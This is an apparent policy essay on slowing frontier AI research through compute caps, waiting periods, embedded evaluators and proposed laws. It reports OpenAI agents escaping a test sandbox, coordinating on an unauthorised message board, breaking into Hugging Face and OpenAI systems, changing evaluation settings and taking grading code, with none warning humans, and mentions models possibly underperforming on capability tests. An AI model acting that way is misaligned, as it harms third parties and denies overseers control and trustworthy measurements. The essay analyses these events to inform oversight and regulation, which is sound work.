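Suppose a company spends $10 million worth of computing power on an experiment that makes its models better. Keeping the result secret gives it an advantage over its rivals, but if it has to publish the result, they get the improvement for free. The company would do better to run that experiment within its 5% allowance and use the 25% for research it doesn't mind sharing. The auditor then has less need to judge the purpose of each project.

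This arrangement is clever, but it has drawbacks. Any capabilities research done under it would spread to every competitor, including companies the rule doesn't cover. A company would also want to keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, so its safety researchers might study systems unlike the ones it uses. The project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would have to make sure that any capabilities advances were still published, so they would still face some of the difficult judgements.

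The project would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities research. It would raise the minimum to 25% only once the research seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capabilities progress. The project also considers an alternative in which the research would stay unpublished. Auditors would check that it concerned safety and estimate how much of a competitive advantage the company could gain by using any capabilities insights in its own models.

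The November plan counts mixed research as capabilities work. This makes the cap harder to weaken, but it also penalises some useful safety research. An experiment that makes the next model both safer and more capable would have to compete for the 20% of computing power allowed for capabilities research. A company under commercial pressure might choose the experiments that only add capability.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that accounting rules should not discourage companies from reducing risks. Larsen and Dean follow this principle when they leave misuse filters outside the cap. Monitoring of research agents should be exempt too. If it counted toward the cap, a company whose monitoring used as much computing power as OpenAI's would have a strong reason to do less of it.

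### Customer data, efficiency and uncounted hardware

Serving customers can contribute to capabilities research if the company trains on what customers write or on the answers they receive. The August proposal would ban companies from doing this and from buying AI-generated data from outside. The November plan would allow training on customer use but count the computing power involved as capabilities work. Companies would probably find that easier to accept. However, the hours spent producing data are a poor measure of its value, and a small share of customer use might provide a large share of the most useful training data.

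Efficiency gains are a more general problem, because a cap limits computing hours, not what a company achieves with them. If better methods let researchers run the same experiments with a third of the computing power, a 15% share does as much as 45% did before. The cap would have to fall to 5% to cancel the gain. The AI Futures Project notes that people would keep finding more efficient ways to run models even during a full pause.

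The project proposes that the government measure what companies' internal models can do and adjust the shares accordingly. A company might train its models to do badly on these measurements, though according to the project, auditors could probably detect that. Adjustments would make the cap more effective but less simple, and companies would have a reason to dispute each measurement that led to a stricter cap.

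As Lifland explains, auditors must check both that the hardware they can see does what the company reports and that the company is using no other hardware. Logs can't establish the second point, so auditors also need an inventory of the company's computing power. Larsen and Dean recommend that each report state that the company is not doing capabilities research on outside hardware. This wouldn't prove that the company was complying, but it would make a violation easier to punish.

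Lifland thinks nearly every other pacing proposal, including rules that require approval for training runs, needs the same kind of verification. He also warns of a "software overhang", in which better methods build up while a rule delays only the training runs. A cap reduces this danger because it slows the experiments too.

But a cap creates a reserve of hardware. A company that raised the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 15% back to 66% would have 4.4 times as much for that research almost at once. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that if an international agreement collapsed, a large stock of computing power could lead to a very fast takeoff. Raising the cap gradually would help, but only if the company or government could still choose to do so.

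### How precise the audit needs to be

Larsen and Dean acknowledge that their basic method has loopholes and cannot reliably verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then.

If this means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reports a 15% capabilities share could really be using 21%. With that 40% increase in computing power, its research would run about 18% faster under Gan's square-root assumption. Research would still be much slower than it was at 66%, so a 15% cap would be weaker but still useful. The same error would matter much more under a 5% cap, where the real share could be 11% and research could run almost 50% faster than the reported share implies. The precision of the audit therefore limits how strict a cap can usefully be.

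The 6% figure is a projection, and a trial at a real company would be a better guide. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, points out that supporting pacing in general is easy, but defending any of the flawed mechanisms for doing it is much harder. A trial would at least show how large this mechanism's flaws are. Companies could first publish audited shares without lowering them. Auditors could then check how often they disagree about the same jobs before much depends on the answer.

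### Who should give up the computing power

Larsen and Dean would take computing power from capabilities research and give most of it to customers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where more computing power for safety research should come from. Taking it from capabilities research delays better models, while taking it from customers gives them less service in the meantime but doesn't change the pace of capabilities research.

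In his main scenario, a company uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. He borrows the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure of a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI in a full-speed takeoff. A regulator tries to reduce that risk within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and no stage of AI development can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might catch up.

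If all the extra computing power is diverted from customers at a constant rate, the safety share can rise from 5% to 14.8%. This reduces the risk from 75% to 57.7% without delaying any new capability. Concentrating the safety work at the start reduces the risk further. In the best schedule Gan found, over a third of computing power goes to safety research at first, the share returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability, and the risk falls to 51%. Early safety research protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less because the company has less hardware and weaker models at that stage. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

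Letting the regulator slow capabilities research as well improved the result by less than one percentage point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to be available without any slowdown, which is a strong argument against a compute cap if several assumptions are right. The most important is probably the productivity of safety research, which Gan set so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Lifland thinks a year or two of safety research will probably not be enough, and anyone who agrees would expect a smaller benefit.

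Gan also assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, that knowledge about weaker models remains just as useful for stronger ones, that the danger ends when the takeoff does, and that the regulator can see and enforce every allocation. He varies some of these assumptions, but the fall from 75% to 51% depends on the scenario as a whole and is not a forecast.

Whether computing power for safety should come from customers or capabilities research also depends on how much hardware customers can use after the takeoff. In the main scenario, completing the takeoff frees the hardware that capabilities research was using. If customers can use it immediately, a delay deprives them of a lot of computing power, so they lose less by giving some up during the takeoff. If customers could use less than 63.5% of all the company's hardware afterwards, some of the safety computing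 power should come from capabilities research.

The threshold moves when research starts with a larger share of computing power, because taking one percentage point from a large research programme slows it less. Once that share exceeds 64%, a company loses less by taking computing power from capabilities research than from customers, however much computing power customers could use later. Larsen and Dean's unpaced company is just above this level, at 66%. Anthropic may also be above 64%. According to its accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to something other than paying customers, but that figure includes free users and some safety work. At shares this high, Gan's model gives some support to taking computing power from capabilities research, even though his headline result seems to favour taking it from customers.

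A larger sacrifice by customers has the same effect. If customers may lose up to 34.5% of their services, they are left with so little computing power that taking more would do a lot of harm, and capabilities research should contribute any computing power that customers could use later.

Gan then asks how much worse a regulator does by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works. Among the possibilities he tested, the difference was small unless safety research also advanced capabilities. When customers could use all the freed hardware, not knowing about this overlap could raise catastrophe risk by up to 5.9 percentage points. The difficulty of separating the two kinds of research therefore makes the right shares harder to choose, as well as harder to check.

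### When caps and waiting periods slow research most

A cap starts to slow research as soon as it takes effect, while a waiting period matters more when each new model greatly speeds up research. In the earlier example, where each new model doubles the speed of research, suppose a cap halves that speed throughout. Under the square-root assumption, this means cutting the research share to a quarter of its original level, for example from 66% to 16.5%.

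| Model being built | Neither | Cap | Nine-month wait | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| B | 6 months | 12 months | 10.5 months | 16.5 months |
| C | 3 months | 6 months | 6 months | 10.5 months |
| D | 1.5 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 6 months |
| E | 0.75 months | 1.5 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Total | 11.25 months | 22.5 months | 24 months | 37.5 months |

The cap doubles every model's development time. The wait makes B's development 75% longer and E's four times as long. Total development time is similar under the two rules, but more of it comes later under the wait, when AI is more capable and, by the AI Futures Project's own argument, extra time is more valuable. In the August simulations, a nine-month rule likewise allowed faster progress than the minimum shares at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones.

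If new models hardly speed up research, the wait also does little to slow it, so people who doubt that a rapid takeoff is coming have less reason to object. A cap would slow research whether or not new models speed it up.

A cap is more useful than a waiting period if AI is already close to dangerous levels, because its effect doesn't depend on several generations of new models. It also limits progress from human ideas and ordinary experiments, which a waiting period does not restrict. Neither is clearly easier to verify. Auditors of a cap have to classify research, while auditors of a waiting period have to check which models took part in it.

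Hubinger would rather restrict the internal use of new models than move computing power. In reply, Lifland and Dean, who post on LessWrong as elifland and romeo, lean slightly towards caps, though one of them says this view could easily change. Ideally they would combine the two, because the cap would take effect at once, before the restriction does. The difference in quality seems small enough to them that people should support either rule if it is much more feasible than the other.

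In the example, combining the cap and the wait adds 26.25 months, slightly more than the 24 months the two rules add separately. The cap makes each model take longer to build, and the wait then delays the use of models that are already late.

### Less work to review

Unlike a waiting period, a cap can reduce the amount of work people have to examine to understand the research. In the earlier example, a company's agents produce 1,000 pieces of work a week and its staff can review 100. If output falls in proportion to computing power, cutting the research share to a quarter of its current level leaves 250 pieces, and staff can review 40% instead of 10%.

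The drop in output may not last. If the company's computing power doubles every six months, its agents will be producing 1,000 pieces a week again after a year. The company could also protect its agents from the cut and run fewer or smaller experiments instead, which would leave reviewers with nearly as much code and analysis as before. To improve oversight, a cap could set a separate limit on research agents' computing power and raise it only as the number of trained reviewers grows.

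The disclosures themselves would probably help, because a company has to know what each job was for and which person or agent started it to classify its research. That record would make unauthorised training runs easier to find, one of the safeguards Clymer and colleagues recommend. An examiner could also use it to choose projects for the comprehension audits Bodkin and colleagues propose. However, AI would do part of the classification, so the company could publish accurate shares while its staff understood little of the research behind them.

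Safety researchers would also have more hardware. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share for other research almost triples, but the plan does not require the company to hire or reassign anyone to use it. Capabilities researchers with less hardware might be willing to move, and more than 100 of Anthropic's technical staff were already moving in November.

In Gan's model, a slowdown can be harmful if people learn too little during it. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to each dangerous model. In his main scenario, the benefit of learning is more than five times as large as the harm from longer exposure. If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as he assumes, the harm exceeds the benefit, and slowing capabilities research without doing more safety research increases the total risk.

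## Audits and evaluators inside AI companies

A waiting period or a compute cap works only if someone outside the company can check that the company follows it. Until recently, the public learned about research inside AI companies mainly from the companies themselves. In the second half of 2026, METR, a nonprofit, investigated an incident at OpenAI and spent eleven weeks measuring the pace of research at Anthropic. METR depended on each company for access.

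### What Anthropic promised

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, independent assessors with ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any promise about pacing and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.

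Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Their access to internal tools and systems is nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, but Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

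METR worked under weaker terms in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). For that October review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, METR had only the internal version of the report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. In November Amodei included embedded evaluators among his five principles for legislation.

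### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The access is similar, but a bank can't send its supervisors away, and the supervisors can order it to change its practices.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke, and isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Under accountants' rules, METR would probably have to withdraw, because an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

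The criticism of METR's authority seems right, but its independence is harder to judge. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access and free tokens. In this respect METR is more independent than accountants, who take fees from the firms they audit. Few people understand frontier training well enough to evaluate it, and many of them have friends at the companies, so a strict rule on social ties would exclude much of the available expertise.

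METR has also been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of later evidence, including its own tests.

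Even bank supervisors can fail to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they had found.

### How METR measured Anthropic's pace

METR's most ambitious investigation asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Most of this work happened before the embedded team started,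 so it is only a partial test of the new arrangement. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. It also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

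| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---:|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The overall judgement was also based on evidence that METR could not publish. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with the judgement.

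Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

In a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and suggested a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The distinction matters because a jump happens only once, while a steeper slope keeps adding progress every month. METR had argued against a jump alone, partly because of the unreleased models.

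All of this concerns tasks where someone can state the problem clearly and grade the answer. Progress on open-ended work, such as choosing a research direction, may have been slower.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, though it was much less sure of this and thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

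Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but they don't contradict a doubling of research speed. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 55% of the research process 12 times faster and left the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs to finish, unchanged, research as a whole would go about twice as fast.

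METR also looked for bottlenecks and found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This suggests that research will not slow down by itself soon. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes more narrowly that a shortage of computing power for experiments can't be as strong a brake as some economists believed, because more research labour has already roughly doubled the pace. The shortage could still become a strong brake later, and progress may also depend on methods that only appear when companies train at larger scales. If computing power becomes the main bottleneck, a compute cap would slow research more than the estimates in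 the previous section suggest.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether that evidence supports the conclusion.

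Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Someone who wants to slow AI research should take the second reason seriously, since a full account of what sped up Anthropic might speed up everyone else. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and Anthropic decided what to remove.

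METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and companies can choose the friendly ones. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

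A second evaluator or a government agency could read the unredacted version without making it public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see it. Each extra reader is also a security risk, and attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

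### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access to private documents allowed it to correct the impression Anthropic had given the public. Anthropic's published August risk report described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

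The difference matters because two is Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra thinks the company has already met it. She did not work on METR's assessment and had not seen the unredacted version, and the assessment covers only well-specified tasks.

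Even if METR had said outright that Anthropic had passed the threshold, the company's policy would not necessarily have required a delay, and METR has no power to impose one. Nothing published connects Anthropic's later training delay to METR's findings.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's other major investigation concerned an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July, the agents escaped from an isolated environment during a hacking test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI disclosed the attack later that month and brought in METR to investigate.

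Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, carried out the investigation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site at OpenAI and published their account on August 26. They found that agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

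An online explainer of METR's data, *The Hugging Face Incident*, covers 1,206 agents, of which about 700 took part in the attack. At least twenty questioned whether they should join in this or other cheating, and three considered warning a human. METR found no evidence that any of them tried to. A company therefore can't count on its agents to report each other, even when some recognise a problem.

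OpenAI's own records contained the agents' transcripts, so people could in principle have discovered the plan by reading them. In practice it took an outside team to turn those transcripts into a public account. The order of events suggests how far understanding lagged:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 12 | The explainer's timeline of agent activity ends |
| July 19 | Five agents break into OpenAI's own research computers |
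| About July 21 | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face |
| August 26 | METR publishes its investigation |

According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (November 2026), agents in the second breach built on other agents' work to run commands, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. If anyone at OpenAI understood the first attack before July 19, they had not yet built safeguards that could stop the second. For the five weeks after the disclosure, the public had to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of what its agents had done.

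METR concluded from the investigation that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. That points to a different remedy, because locking up the answers alone would leave the motive in place. Cotra, one of the investigators, says that a careful reader of the report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. Readers of the Anthropic assessment can't do that, though the two reports aren't directly comparable, because describing how agents misbehaved gives away fewer trade secrets than describing how a company trains its models.

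METR could not order OpenAI to change anything, but its report had influence. Amodei gave the incident as one of two reasons for his September call to slow down, cited METR's account of it, and urged all frontier companies to act as if the same thing had happened to them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Five weeks after METR published, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni denied the allegation in an open letter on October 8, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the dismissed researchers had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

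Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

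OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a significant breach of trust and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company was not more specific, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the three shared. Both could be partly true, since an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still pass on something the company never agreed to share. A company needs to be able to enforce limits on what employees share, or it will let fewer evaluators in.

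The effect on outside review may be similar either way. The researchers wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Employees who aren't sure what they can safely say will probably tell an evaluator as little as possible. METR's work at Anthropic drew on about fifteen interviews, and guarded answers could have hidden the disagreement over what was causing the acceleration. Companies could reduce the problem by writing down exactly what staff may tell evaluators, and by giving evaluators direct access to records so that reviews depend less on individual employees' willingness to speak.

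### What state laws require

Three US states have passed laws requiring some disclosure or auditing. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | In force | Main duties relevant to outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
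| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an annual independent audit, starting in 2028 |

Of the three state laws, California's most clearly covers internal research. Large developers must address catastrophic risks from internal use of their own models in their frameworks, and must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks. New York amended its law to follow California's closely, so it should cover internal use similarly. Illinois's audits will probably examine internal research only as far as the company's own commitments cover it. None of the three laws limits how fast a company may do research or requires approval before an AI takes part in it.

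The incident rules are also narrower than they look. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody, and they attacked another company during a test that was not meant to make them do that. Lawyers could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the law covered the incident.

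Reporting deadlines matter once a company discovers an attack. If a company discovered an attack like the first one on July 12, a 72-hour rule would require a report by July 15, four days before the second breach. A 15-day rule would require one by July 27, eight days after it. But the clock starts only at discovery, so a short deadline doesn't help if the company isn't reading its logs.

Penalties are small. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue. California's whistleblower protections cover reports to the authorities and to people inside the company who can investigate, but not conversations with a private evaluator such as METR.

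### What an audit can do for pacing

Audits work best on precise claims. Cotra thinks companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence. Pacing rules allow more precise claims, such as "No one used this model for capabilities research in its first 14 days" or a published share of computing power. Apart from disputes over classification, these are either true or false, and an evaluator with access to the company's logs could check them more easily than a claim that a model is safe.

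Checking after the fact may still be too slow. Suppose a law imposes a 60-day wait and a company breaks it on day 20. If an evaluator notices at once but needs eleven weeks to investigate, as METR did for its assessment of Anthropic, the findings arrive on day 97, more than a month after the wait has ended. The new model will have been doing research for most of that time. METR's review of the risk from Anthropic's July 15 models appeared 113 days later. If research were moving at twice its earlier pace, a delay that long would cover more progress than seven months did before.

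The abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). And six evaluators can't watch much directly when Anthropic has about 30,000 agents, or 5,000 for each evaluator. They have to rely on samples, the company's automated monitoring and their own AI tools. METR used most of the free tokens Anthropic gave it for data analysis, which saved a small team a great deal of work. But if evaluators use a company's own model to examine that company, a fault in the model could affect both the research and the check on it.

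An audit slows research only if someone has to act on the result. A rule could require the evaluator's approval before a large training run or before a new model starts doing research. Like any other review gate, the evaluator would then have limited capacity, and every week spent on an examination would cost the company money. The company would have more reason to press for quick approval or to replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. The evaluator would therefore need a fixed term, a budget the company doesn't control and a staff that grows with the amount of research.

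A simpler rule would set the consequences in advance. For example, Anthropic could promise that if METR found anyone using a new model for forbidden research during the 14-day wait, the wait would restart. The embedded team would only need to report what it found in the logs, and Anthropic could adopt the rule without waiting for a law.

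## Proposed laws and the race with China

Amodei will not adopt a longer waiting period unless his competitors have to follow the same rule, and only a government can make them. By early December 2026, none of the main proposals for a federal law to pace AI research had passed. The closest thing to a national policy was a two-page voluntary agreement.

### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, together with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, "super intelligence" here is only Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of controls that companies agreed to set up:

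1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

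The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. According to WebIndia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Accord creates no legal duties for now, but Trump called it morally binding. He said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

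Because the controls apply during training, they cover models that the public never sees. But none of the four layers limits the speed of research, sets a level of danger at which work must stop, or lets an outsider stop it, so a company could automate all of its research next year and still comply in full. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate as the company itself intends.

Amodei describes the Accord as advocating steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. But he wants evaluators who are there all the time, and an assessor who visited once a year would seem to satisfy the Accord.

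### From reporting duties to a ban

Some bills before Congress would make companies report on what their internal models do. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, according to IFP. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up or automate AI research. The government could learn from these reports that research was accelerating, but the reports wouldn't slow it.

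Amodei's five principles would add limits on how companies develop and use frontier models. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check the company's safety practices. The company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model for capabilities research. The government could also block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, provided it followed a defined administrative process.

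Anthropic had been less demanding a few weeks earlier. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company was circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

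"Imminent" is a hard standard to meet for this kind of danger. If independent assessors estimated that a company had a 2% chance each month of losing control of its AI, most people would want the government to step in, but a judge might not call the catastrophe imminent. Amodei's November version removes that obstacle, but it is only an outline. Anthropic's next draft bill will show how much of it the company is ready to propose as law.

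A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had set rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The new department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, so internal research would not be exempt. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced closure.

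Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill's penalties include prison, so companies would also need a clearer definition than it gives. A prosecutor could argue that current models already match people across a broad range of tasks, while a defence lawyer could cite Epoch AI's November tests, in which six recent models struggled with ordinary research work.

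In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). That ban would still need to define recursive self-improvement. AI already writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, so a ban on using AI to build better AI would halt nearly everything the company does. A ban on only full recursive self-improvement would be easy to evade, because a company could keep one person in the loop to approve changes without reading them.

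| Proposal | Trigger | Limit | Enforcer | Research inside companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | None | None on pace | The companies | Monitored during training |
| Institute for Progress plan | A named research activity crosses a risk threshold | Staff and computing power move to other uses | Undecided, with guidelines from a federal AI centre | The main target |
| Amodei's five principles | A new or significantly better frontier model | A 60–90 day wait, and a block if the risk is unacceptable | A government agency | Covered from the start of training |
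| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human-level ability across many tasks, or the ability to disempower humanity | A permanent ban, and a pause until rules exist | A new federal department | Covered at every stage |

### The Institute for Progress plan

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the government to prepare for a slowdown without starting one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, consulting AI companies, chipmakers and evaluators such as METR. It might, for instance, single out agents that change a model's reward signal and approve their own changes.

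CAISI would then write guidelines that set a threshold for unacceptable risk from these activities. The guidelines would also specify how much human oversight the work requires and what a company should do when it reaches a given level of capability or risk.

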